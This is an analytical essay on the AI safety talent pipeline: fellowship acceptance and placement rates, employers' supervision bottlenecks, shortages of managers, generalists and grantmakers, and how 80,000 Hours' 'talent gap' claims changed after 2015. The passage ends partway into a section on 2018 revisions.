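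Enough mentors volunteered to supervise nearly three times as many fellows as MATS planned to take, which is evidence against the claim that fellowships can't grow because senior researchers have no time to mentor. Some of those volunteers may have been too inexperienced or had research plans that MATS thought unpromising. Even so, by summer 2026 MATS had found 100 mentors it wanted for 120 fellows, up from 57 mentors for 98 fellows a year earlier.

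Hiring a researcher takes more time and money than mentoring a fellow. MATS pays its fellows and asks mentors to meet each one for at least an hour a week over 10 to 12 weeks. An employer has to supervise a new employee all year and pay their salary. A researcher who is willing to mentor a fellow for the summer may have neither the time nor the budget to hire that person in the autumn.

Money can limit fellowships as well. For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow a $5,000 monthly stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Ten weeks of both cost about $30,000 per fellow. At that rate, taking all 63 people on the summer waiting list would have cost nearly $2 million, not counting housing and staff.

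### The same people at several programmes

Other fellowships are about as hard to get into. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week programme in London for about 25 people at a time, says it typically accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, or 5.8 per cent. Weronika Zurek, who reviewed the evidence on hiring and training in AI safety in spring 2026, found in her own research, unpublished at the time, that many fellowships accept less than 3 per cent of applicants.

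The labs' programmes are harder to compare because Anthropic and OpenAI don't give applicant numbers in their announcements. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot fellowship to run from September to the following February. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors, but no access to the company's internal systems.

As with job applications, adding up the totals would count many people more than once. In an unusually detailed account, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying to seven programmes, which took about 60 hours in all. The results varied a good deal:

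- SPAR, a remote and unpaid programme, sent a rejection, which surprised the two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag. After talking to Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, yeedrag got a place.
- MATS took 22 hours and ended without an offer, despite full marks on the coding test.
- Astra, run by the Constellation research centre, made an offer after tests that included a five-hour research exercise. It accepted the same references and coding score as MATS.
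- ERA, another full-time fellowship, made an offer after only three and a half hours of work.
- LASR, based in London, offered a final interview, which yeedrag declined after accepting Astra's place.

MARS, another mentoring programme, rejected yeedrag in the second round, and an application for an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI was still undecided. Astra and ERA both accepted yeedrag, whom MATS rejected, and the ERA offer went unused. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an earlier applicant who was invited to interview by twelve mentors and accepted by five, but chose to do something else.

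yeedrag also passes on acceptance rates heard from others: about 18 per cent at SPAR, 8 per cent at MATS and 1 per cent at ERA. These are hearsay, but a high rate at SPAR is plausible. It took about 300 people in one batch, and a programme with no stipends or housing to pay for can expand cheaply.

Acceptance rates fall when people apply to more programmes, even if the number of people and places stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people want a fellowship and five programmes have 40 places each. If each person applies to one programme and applications are spread evenly, each programme gets 200 applications and can admit 20 per cent. If each person applies to all five, each programme gets 1,000 applications and can admit only 4 per cent. In both cases, 200 of the 1,000 people can get a place.

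Now suppose all five programmes want the same 20 people. Those 20 receive 100 offers and turn down 80. Programmes can fill the declined places from a good waiting list, but without one, a programme may reject 96 per cent of its applicants and still start with empty places.

Zurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Declined offers may be part of the reason. For policy fellowships, she suggests that too few applicants may meet the basic requirements.

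Applicants' chances also vary widely around the average acceptance rate. In a discussion of Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, an applicant argued that a few people probably have a very good chance while most have almost none. Figures from MATS's empirical track support this. Applicants with scores in the top fifth had a 29 per cent chance of appearing on a stream's list, compared with about 2 per cent for those in the bottom three-fifths.

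Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates across the field stayed roughly constant for about two years because programmes grew along with interest. Its own programme grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If the guess is right, the low acceptance rates reflect a field that was already crowded rather than a sudden rush of applicants.

Programmes also spend time assessing people whom another programme has just assessed. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising candidates so that other programmes can assess these candidates faster. This could save a lot of time. If each of the 2,077 people who got no offer from MATS in summer 2026 spent five hours applying, the total would be more than five years of full-time work.

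### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that 80 per cent of participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. How well these figures measure whether participants found jobs depends on who answered and what counted as work.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent said they worked on alignment, 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent as independent researchers. Only one respondent worked on making AI more capable.

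These percentages imply about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were working on alignment. If none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing so, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them were, it would be 90 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely, but people with a good job in the field have more reason to answer, so the true share is probably below 78 per cent. The share depends just as much on what counts as working on alignment. Only about 35 people reported a job or internship, and independent researchers living on savings or short grants don't fill employers' vacancies.

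A later MATS survey drew 123 replies, and MATS warns that successful alumni are overrepresented. Most respondents worked at safety organisations, but they credited the programme mainly with connections and a stronger CV, and less with new skills. If they are right, fellowships partly help employers find people who were already capable. That makes hiring easier but adds fewer researchers to the field than the placement rate suggests.

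Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by examining 647 profiles from nine programmes. Clay also put the share still in AI safety at around 80 per cent, but he used no formal definition and described his method as eyeballing it. His sample includes people who were still on a fellowship, which tends to raise the share. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, had gone to frontier labs in roles outside the safety teams.

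His counts of people who did more than one fellowship are more reliable. Of the 647, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done another programme, and 72 (11.1 per cent) had done so afterwards. Of ERA's fellows, 20 per cent went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 per cent of those at MATS. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher with a PhD on alignment who had already completed LASR and MATS.

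Placement figures are harder to interpret when alumni go on to another fellowship. Pivotal, for example, names Anthropic's fellowship among the places its alumni have gone. If someone moves from Pivotal to Anthropic's programme and then to a third, the first two programmes can both report that their alumnus works in AI safety before any employer has hired that person. A second fellowship may still be what someone needs, since three months is a short time to change careers.

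Extensions have a similar effect. MATS accepts about 80 per cent of the fellows who apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and in a recent cohort Pivotal accepted about 90 per cent of those who applied to stay for up to six more months. Half a year after the main programme, many of these fellows would therefore still be working on safety with funding from the fellowship.

Anthropic's figures are clearer because they count people the company itself hired. An earlier announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, stated that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined Anthropic full time and over 80 per cent produced papers. In its current announcement, Anthropic reports that it hired over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts and that over 65 per cent published.

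The lower figures don't necessarily mean later fellows were weaker. They have had less time to publish or get a job, and the programme has grown to more than 200 fellows since early 2025. If 35 per cent of 200 joined Anthropic, that would be 70 people, a large number compared with the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted there in September 2025. The fellowship evidently works as a four-month job trial for Anthropic, and many junior researchers pass it.

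### Fellows and junior jobs

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programmes in 2026. The best-known full-time programmes can account for only a small part of that total. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, which would mean about 360 fellows a year if each cohort were as large as the summer one. Pivotal takes a few dozen. Most of the rest must come from smaller, shorter or part-time programmes, whose alumni may not find work as often as those of MATS.

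The estimate probably also counts some people twice. If one fellow in ten finished two programmes within the year, 2,250 completed fellowships would represent about 2,050 people.

That is still nearly twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field. If 80 per cent of the fellows found safety jobs at the organisations on his list, those organisations would more than double in size within a year. His two counts suggest growth of 24 to 31 per cent, which would add only about 150 to 190 technical researchers. Even if a tenth of the existing researchers left, opening another 60 posts, there would be at least eight fellows for every opening.

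A wider definition of the field makes the mismatch smaller but doesn't remove it. If the field had 3,000 people and grew by 25 per cent a year, it would add 750 posts, enough for a little over a third of the fellows if experienced people took none of them. Job postings suggest a similar gap. The 80,000 Hours board carried fewer than 400 non-policy research postings a year, and most AI jobs on it were for people with at least a year of experience.

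Not every fellow is looking for a job. Some are students who return to their degrees, and some of Pivotal's alumni have started PhDs at Oxford and Stanford. Others will go into universities or product teams, where they may do useful safety work that the narrow counts leave out. But there are very likely more fellows who want a junior research post at a safety organisation than there are such posts. A beginner who can't find one may therefore still be capable, and may do a second fellowship mainly for lack of a job.

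Extra places for beginners would lengthen this queue unless employers also created more junior posts. Zurek thinks new training programmes could still do a lot of good if they draw on more senior people or prepare fellows for the jobs employers struggle to fill.

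## Interviews with hiring managers

Fellowships train far more people than the field has junior posts for, yet METR and other employers say they can't find staff. MATS has twice interviewed people who hire for AI safety about what they need. By late 2025, the interviewees' main explanation for this mismatch was that senior researchers have too little time to supervise newcomers, so employers turn down promising juniors and compete for the few people who can work without supervision.

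### Whom MATS asked

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) draws on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. The team wanted to check a claim they kept hearing, that the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found it only partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than new ideas. Small organisations usually had plenty of ideas from their founders.

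John Teichman of MATS did all 23 interviews for the follow-up in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviewees were founders, hiring managers, or team or programme leads. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, and yams and colleagues had thought their own governance material too thin to report, so both studies mainly cover technical work.

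MATS calls the follow-up a synthesis of impressions. Neither study reports how many interviewees held each view or how many positions were vacant, so readers may not be able to distinguish a manager who would like ten more researchers from one with approval to hire ten. MATS is also most familiar with the employers that hire its alumni, and may have missed those that recruit from universities or the wider software industry.

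### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

yams and colleagues sort safety researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and usually work on a research agenda that somebody else has set. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. MATS counts its own staff among the Amplifiers. Experienced people often fit more than one type.

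Some types are also easier for the field to get more of than others. Many people outside AI safety already have an Amplifier's skills. Engineers and scientists from other fields can become Iterators, though they may need six months or more of extra training. Connectors take the longest, because they seem to develop mainly through years of argument with other people in the field.

In 2024, the types that employers wanted depended on what kind of organisation they ran:

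| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Academics also wanted Iterators most, but valued Connectors more than labs and small organisations did. The labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Small organisations had little use for another Connector, because most of them existed to pursue one founder's ideas. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

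The funders' answer is evidence against a general shortage of researchers. They said they had plenty of talented applicants for independent work, but wished more of them would propose projects within a few established lines of research. MATS was also getting many aspiring Connectors, but few employers wanted to hire them.

In late 2025, technical organisations still mostly wanted Iterators. MATS didn't repeat the breakdown by size, but it distinguished two kinds of safety job at frontier labs. Researchers test new ideas, while implementers build the successful ones into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill most implementation jobs with their own engineers. Those jobs require years of experience with large software systems, and outsiders can't study the work through a fellowship.

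Policy employers wanted Amplifiers who could turn technical findings into action. They often met technically strong candidates who didn't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Most of the technical organisations expected to value Connectors more within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

These preferences may not last. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about what they would need in future. Teichman said in reply to a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the first study had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that labs were now looking for Iterators who also had a Connector's judgement.

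The rankings also don't show how many people of each type employers need. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team objected that management was the most important role it was hiring for and had been hard to fill. One of the 2024 authors replied that this was compatible with the findings, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors." Such a team needs five times as many Iterators as Amplifiers, but it has to find some of the managers before it can take on the Iterators.

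Another commenter compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want to asking companies how many chief executives they want, since most will say they already have one. A field that needs new organisations may need many more founders, a question the 2024 report covers only briefly, by design.

### Why employers turn juniors away

According to MATS, the problem begins with organisations' limited capacity to absorb new staff. If an organisation has money to hire but its senior researchers can't supervise any more people, it looks for recruits who can set their own research agenda and be useful from the start. These are mostly experienced researchers, and other employers want them for the same reason.

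Hiring mistakes also do more harm when supervision is scarce, because a new researcher who needs help every day takes time from a senior colleague who has none to spare. Employers therefore want strong evidence that a candidate can work alone. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose judgement they know, more than interviews or publications. One interviewee said that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A capable person whom nobody in the field has worked with may never be seriously considered.

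Fellowships help employers assess candidates because a mentor can watch someone work for several months. But some employers told MATS that three months is too short to distinguish a fellow who can work independently from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

If the mechanism works as MATS describes, an employer can reject hundreds of capable juniors and honestly say that it can't find anyone to hire. This conclusion is more believable because it is awkward for MATS, which trains juniors. MATS's finding that fellowships play a "crucial role" in hiring suits its interests better, so it calls for more caution.

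Some larger, well-established organisations were an important exception. They had clear capacity to take on more people but no approved posts for them. More senior researchers wouldn't have led to more junior jobs there, because these organisations weren't using the supervisors they had. MATS doesn't name them or say how many there were. If they include the biggest employers in the field, a lack of approved posts could account for more of the missing jobs than a lack of supervisors does.

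### How fast could the field absorb newcomers?

In an invented example, a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise 3 juniors, so employers have room for 300 juniors. A junior takes 3 years to become a senior. If 1,000 capable people apply, 700 don't get a job, and there are no places for next year's applicants. More money doesn't help either group of applicants.

After three years, the 300 juniors have become seniors, bringing the total to 400 seniors, with room for 1,200 juniors. After six years there are 1,600 seniors. Real employers would spread their hiring more evenly, but as long as they kept every place full, the number of seniors would still quadruple every three years.

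More generally, let *n* be the number of juniors each senior can supervise, *s* the share of juniors who become seniors, and *T* the number of years this takes. The number of seniors grows by a factor of (1 + *ns*)^(1/*T*) each year. With the numbers above, that is 4^(1/3), or about 59 per cent growth a year. The formula assumes that no seniors leave, and that juniors who don't become seniors either leave or stop needing supervision.

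| Change to the example | Growth in seniors per year | Seniors after six years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 1,600 |
| Each senior supervises 6 juniors | 91% | 4,900 |
| Half of juniors become seniors | 36% | 625 |
| A third of juniors become seniors | 26% | 400 |
| Juniors take 6 years to become seniors | 26% | 400 |
| Juniors take 18 months to become seniors | 152% | 25,600 |

Growth depends most on how long juniors take to become seniors. Doubling that time cuts growth from 59 to 26 per cent. Halving either the share of juniors who become seniors or the number of juniors per senior cuts it to 36 per cent.

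McAleese's counts suggest that the number of technical safety researchers grew by 24 to 31 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. The original example allows growth about twice as fast, so if its numbers were right for AI safety, something other than supervision limited growth. But if only a third of juniors ever become able to supervise, or if it takes them six years, the limit is close to the actual growth rate. Nobody seems to have measured any of these quantities, and the interviews can't show whether supervision is the main constraint or one of several.

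Recruiting experienced people from outside the field would raise the limit without the wait. If 50 senior researchers arrived from universities or industry, the field in the example could immediately take on another 150 juniors, and it would have 50% more seniors in every later year. This only works if the newcomers can supervise safety research soon after they arrive. Zurek, whose review drew on about three years of published material, accepts MATS's account of the bottleneck, which is why she prefers programmes aimed at senior people.

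### Managers, operations staff and security experts

Some of the supervision may not require a senior researcher. Many juniors need someone to keep a project on schedule, notice when they are stuck and help them work with the rest of the team. Zurek reports that research managers are especially hard to find and argues that they don't have to be great researchers.

The need for managers in 2024 was greatest at organisations approaching 20 staff. Several said that people with a strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so they preferred candidates with good people skills and some knowledge of AI safety. About eighteen months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS, who oversaw the 2024 study, still called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building.

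How scarce managers are depends partly on how employers design the job. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted a manager who had research or engineering experience, was good at managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. One of the 2024 authors predicted that if the shortage became serious enough, Anthropic would relax these requirements, as Google DeepMind had done by splitting the job between people managers and research leads.

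In 2025, Clay, who also studied where fellows go, argued that training programmes produce too many researchers and too few people for other roles. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for non-researchers. Many AI safety organisations grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Clay also cited a survey of 25 of the movement's leaders, in which leadership, policy expertise and media skills ranked highest. The survey covered the whole movement, so it may not reflect what AI safety employers need.

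Clay thought employers would unfairly prefer a former researcher to an experienced manager with a business degree. Someone who had hired for technical teams replied that he would choose the researcher, because he could train a researcher to be an adequate manager but couldn't teach the manager enough about the technical work to set priorities. Clay said this had changed his mind. If the reply is right, a technical team can't easily fix a shortage of research managers by hiring managers from other industries.

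In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates made the boldest claim that other staff are scarcer than researchers, in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They count founders as generalists. They expected programmes for non-research roles to train only about 300 people that year, compared with at least 2,000 in research fellowships. They wrote that many organisations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post, but may get hundreds of applications for other posts, with only zero to five meeting the core requirements.

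If that is true, many employers of researchers have no shortage. But METR complains that a lack of talent holds it back. The claim of dozens of qualified applicants for one post is mostly about technical nonprofits, policy nonprofits and think tanks, which may have lower requirements than METR, and "qualified" may mean only that a candidate is good enough to consider. Still, the two claims are hard to reconcile without knowing which posts each refers to.

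Topaz and colleagues based their claim on about 30 conversations with senior people, two years of running training programmes and their own hiring. They didn't name the employers because they hadn't asked permission, and they didn't say how many posts were unfilled. They were also announcing a new programme for generalists and asked readers to apply.

Their core requirements are strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. An experienced manager from another field could lack only the second, and readers disagreed about whether that should matter. One reader, who ran programmes at a think tank working on dozens of subjects, thought a good manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks. agucova replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that in his experience newcomers can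 take months to understand the field's priorities well enough, and often never do.

The number of suitable generalists depends on how much training they need. If three weeks is enough, employers are turning down people they could use. If training takes months of a senior colleague's time, generalists face the same supervision problem as junior researchers.

Zurek found that senior operations roles, such as head of operations or chief of staff, were the hardest to fill. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed junior people and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. Her evidence includes five unpublished interviews she conducted with senior operations professionals. The gap may vary between employers. In another round of interviews that spring, the head of a small research organisation said operations hiring was not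 among its top problems, because it had recently filled the post through a referral.

There is good evidence of demand for information security staff, but less evidence that they are scarce. Nearly half the lab postings on the 80,000 Hours board require security skills, and Zurek notes that few programmes train people for AI security. But Anthropic found security staff among its own product engineers, so a large lab may have sources of staff that a small nonprofit lacks.

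The claim that generalists are scarcest has spread quickly. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, announced an online event called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, and the announcement says that two recent analyses "converge" on the claim. It draws the same contrast as Topaz and colleagues, between dozens of qualified applicants for research posts and only a few for others. Zurek's review also relies on their post, along with Clay and MATS's interviews. She warns that most of her information comes from a few people and organisations that publish a lot, above all MATS and, on grantmaking, staff of Coefficient Giving. Four sources that make the same claim may therefore rest on only one or two sets of conversations.

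### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which AI safety projects get philanthropic money, and they sometimes recruit founders for new organisations. In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide did this work, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He said he had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He expected these grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be at least $17 million to $33 million each on the narrower estimate.

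Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog 2026) that his team routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that it had extended the deadline for its current round because too few people had applied. This is better evidence of scarcity than most of the interview evidence, because he describes what happened when an employer with money tried to hire. But he was recruiting when he wrote it, and he gave no numbers.

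A nonprofit often can't open a post until a funder has approved the money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that grantmakers' limited capacity could delay much of the new funding by years. Staff of Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours, contributed to the guide. If the warning is right, some researchers lack jobs because funders haven't yet reviewed the grant applications for those posts.

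The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced. He said that if grantmakers needed about six years' experience, as he had understood from Hazell, organisations should say so in their job advertisements. Otherwise, he argued, thousands of very smart people respond to a plea for help and the organisation rejects them all. He had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply. He also thought he could name five organisations that could make good use of another $10 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of safety work, takes on temporary grantmakers, sometimes including Alexander, who allocate millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two.

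lukeprog replied that several of his own team had joined straight from university and soon moved a lot of money. Hazell, too, said he hadn't meant that grantmakers must be senior. But Coefficient Giving can hire only so many people early in their careers before it needs more experienced managers for them. The funder therefore describes the same limit on junior hiring that MATS heard about from research organisations. Another commenter added that the graduates he had mentioned all went to Harvard or Oxford.

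Other commenters questioned whether more grantmakers were the answer. Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated McAleese's counts to about 1,400 people working on AI safety and divided by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work at labs or in government and don't need grants, so he expected each grantmaker to handle more. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the total was probably too low, and that it would be better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Her team spends much of its time creating new organisations, which takes far longer than renewing a grant.

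Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell said funders were already less thorough than a year earlier. An employer can apparently relieve its own shortage partly by accepting less certainty, at the risk of paying for worse projects.

### Scarce people or excessive standards?

Alexander's complaint suggests a rival explanation, that enough capable people apply but employers ask for too much or fail to recognise them. The main evidence for this comes from *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which reports 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with heads of organisations and people who recruit or match candidates.

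One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager said that hiring rounds routinely produced at least 20 candidates who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate spent eight months on an eight-stage process for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. This was more than the candidate would have expected for a more senior job in another industry.

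Employers don't always know how to judge what they are testing. Some interviewers asked questions written largely by an AI system. One recruiter had to look for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either. Several employers checked whether candidates knew the AI safety community's vocabulary and attended its events, tests that someone with 15 years' experience elsewhere is unlikely to pass.

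Other findings from the same interviews support the employers' caution. Some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. At one organisation, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This suggests that CVs are a poor guide, so employers have reason to test candidates carefully. It also means that employers who screen by CV probably reject some of the best people.

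These interviews provide little evidence about alignment researchers in particular. The 18 professionals came from fields such as policy, law, operations and communications as well as technology, and most got in touch after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to get into the field. People who had found jobs quickly would have had less reason to respond. The interviews with MATS have the opposite bias, because a manager is more likely to blame a lack of supervisors or suitable people than their own judgement of candidates.

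The two explanations also overlap, because an employer with little time to supervise has good reason to demand more from candidates, and applicants will see those demands as unreasonable. Whether the employer should wait for a better candidate depends on how much better a hire waiting would produce.

Suppose a hypothetical employer is planning for the next 36 months. A good hire does useful work for every month in the job, while a bad one contributes nothing and takes up 6 months of colleagues' time. After an eight-month search, the employer has a 90 per cent chance of a good hire, who then has 28 months left. The expected gain is 0.9 × 28 − 0.1 × 6, or 24.6 months of work. Hiring at once with a 60 per cent chance of success gives 0.6 × 36 − 0.4 × 6, or 19.2 months, so it is better to wait. But if the chance of success is already 80 per cent, hiring at once gives 27.6 months and is the better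 choice. The two options are equal when an immediate hire has about a 73 per cent chance of success.

Employers rarely learn how accurate their hiring decisions are because they don't see how the people they rejected would have done. A group of employers could find out by offering paid trials of several months to a few candidates who narrowly missed an offer, and recording how much supervision each one needed. If most soon worked well alone, the standards were too high. If they took up much of a senior researcher's week, the employers were right to be cautious, and hiring more people like them would require more supervisors.

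## How claims of shortage and surplus have changed since 2015

By 2018, 80,000 Hours had been telling effective altruists for three years that their movement needed people more than money. Employers and rejected applicants were already arguing over whether capable people were scarce or hiring standards were too high.

### The talent gap of 2015

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), 80,000 Hours used "talent gap" to mean what people now call being talent-constrained. A field can be talent-constrained even if it has no unfilled jobs.

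80,000 Hours gave AI safety as one example of a shortage of people. Two university institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, had just raised large grants and might not be able to fill all their positions. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. 80,000 Hours knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought too few people were able to do it.

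The Open Philanthropy grant is the strongest evidence here, because a funder with far more money stopped at $1 million when it ran out of good proposals. But good proposals can also be scarce because nobody knows what research would help, and 80,000 Hours reported that some funders doubted the problem was tractable. The unfilled positions were only a forecast, and nobody can check the views attributed to unnamed billionaires.

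80,000 Hours didn't expect higher salaries to help much, since the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested. It also expected the gap to widen. It thought donations from people "earning to give", who take well-paid jobs in order to donate, would grow about tenfold within a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy's giving would rise from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It knew of nothing that would increase the number of workers as quickly. In Arrow and Capron's terms, it was predicting a dynamic shortage caused by new money.

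### What leaders said a hire was worth

80,000 Hours suggested measuring a talent gap by asking leaders how they would trade off donations against hires. It had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions.

It then asked leaders of effective altruist organisations a similar question in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). In 2018 it asked them to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working for three years, for them or anyone else, and to name the payment that would make them indifferent to the loss. A leader who answered $450,000 would refuse to lose the person for $400,000 but agree for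 $500,000.

| Recent hire | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

80,000 Hours called the answers very similar in the two years, although the median for senior hires had tripled. That increase doesn't show that senior people had become scarcer, because the 2017 question was about a three-year delay in a hire's availability rather than an interruption, and the respondents weren't all the same. With fewer than 30 answers, spread over a fiftyfold range, the median could also change a lot by chance. A single outlier raised the 2017 average for senior hires from $3.6 million to $7.6 million.

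Few of the answers can have been about alignment researchers. Of the 37 respondents in 2018, only five came from OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI and AI Impacts, one from each. A few others worked partly on AI at broader institutes. Typical senior hires were chief executives and directors of operations or research, and typical junior hires included events organisers and web developers.

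Another, more relevant question in the 2018 survey asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, with most between $350,000 and $8.2 million. The figure covers a career rather than three years, because the person would otherwise not have been in the community. 80,000 Hours also warned that respondents may have made different assumptions about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, such as funding similar work that year or spending it on global health thirty years later.

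Leaders gave less dramatic answers when the questions were more conventional. In 2017 they thought, on average, that doubling their pool of talent would let them do 48 per cent more good, compared with 36 per cent more from doubling their funding.

The 2018 leaders also picked the skills they would need more of over five years, both for their own organisation and for effective altruism as a whole. Eleven chose machine learning or AI expertise for their own organisation, and 19 for the movement. For government and policy experts, the numbers were 7 and 23. Much of the reported gap was therefore need-based, since many leaders thought the movement needed experts they didn't expect to hire themselves.

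They also seemed to place a high value on hiring soon. 80,000 Hours asked them how long a delay would make two good hires worth only as much as one equally good hire now. An answer of *X* years implies an annual discount rate *r*, where (1 + *r*)^*X* = 2. The median answer was two years, which implies a rate of 41 per cent. Three leaders said six months, which implies 300 per cent. 80,000 Hours put little weight on these rates, partly because some respondents had no use for a second person with the same skills.

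### Why the dollar values misled people

A leader answering the question about recent hires should ask for *H*/*m* dollars, where *H* is the good a hire does in three years and *m* is the good an extra donated dollar does. The answer can be high because the hire is excellent or because the organisation has little use for more money. If an organisation raises so much that an extra dollar does a third as much good as before, the answer triples even though the hire is no better.

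In 2019, 80,000 Hours published *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which listed easy fundraising among its explanations for the high values leaders put on recent hires. Leaders could in principle have passed spare money on to other groups, which would limit the effect of easy fundraising on the figures, but they may not have considered this. Most answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and 80,000 Hours believed mistakes had probably pushed the figures up.

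The question was also about someone the employer had already found, trained and come to trust, while most readers wanted to know what the next recruit would be worth. The person who wrote the question conceded in a forum post that the framing was "probably a mistake" (80000_Hours, 2018, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*).

The 2019 article illustrates this with an example in which each hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000. After subtracting the management time, the employer gains $50,000 from the first, $10,000 from the second and nothing from the third. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the next one but is worth five times as much to the employer. An employer could therefore dread losing the first and have no reason to hire the third. According to 80,000 Hours,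 the organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people in the past year, which was more than critics assumed but still a modest number.

Some employers said the reported shortage did not match their experience. One who had hired for Rethink Priorities, a research group, and for two other charities had found junior staff easily, had turned away strong senior applicants, and would not have given up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire. Staff at another charity said lack of money was by far their main constraint. Others in the discussion suggested that charities working on poverty or animals could recruit from a much larger pool than those concerned with the far future. The Rethink employer doubted this, since he too screened for commitment to effective altruism. If the pools did differ, a survey of the whole effective altruism movement could understate the shortage in AI safety.

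A reader in the same discussion worked out what an extra applicant is worth when others are waiting. Suppose Alice would produce $500,000 of value a year in a job, and Ben, the next best candidate, would produce $400,000. The employer gains only $100,000 a year from Alice's application. The world gains nearly $500,000 if Ben does something nearly as useful elsewhere, but only $100,000 if he finds nothing useful to do. The reader had once assumed that Ben would find similarly useful work. By 2018 he thought it more likely than not that Ben would spend a long time out of work or keep his old job, because so many good people were already looking for junior posts.

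### Second thoughts, 2018 and 2019

In November 2018 the organisation that had popularised the phrase advised people to avoid it. In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, 80,000 Hours explained that fields lack particular skills and not talent in general. For AI it named four groups:

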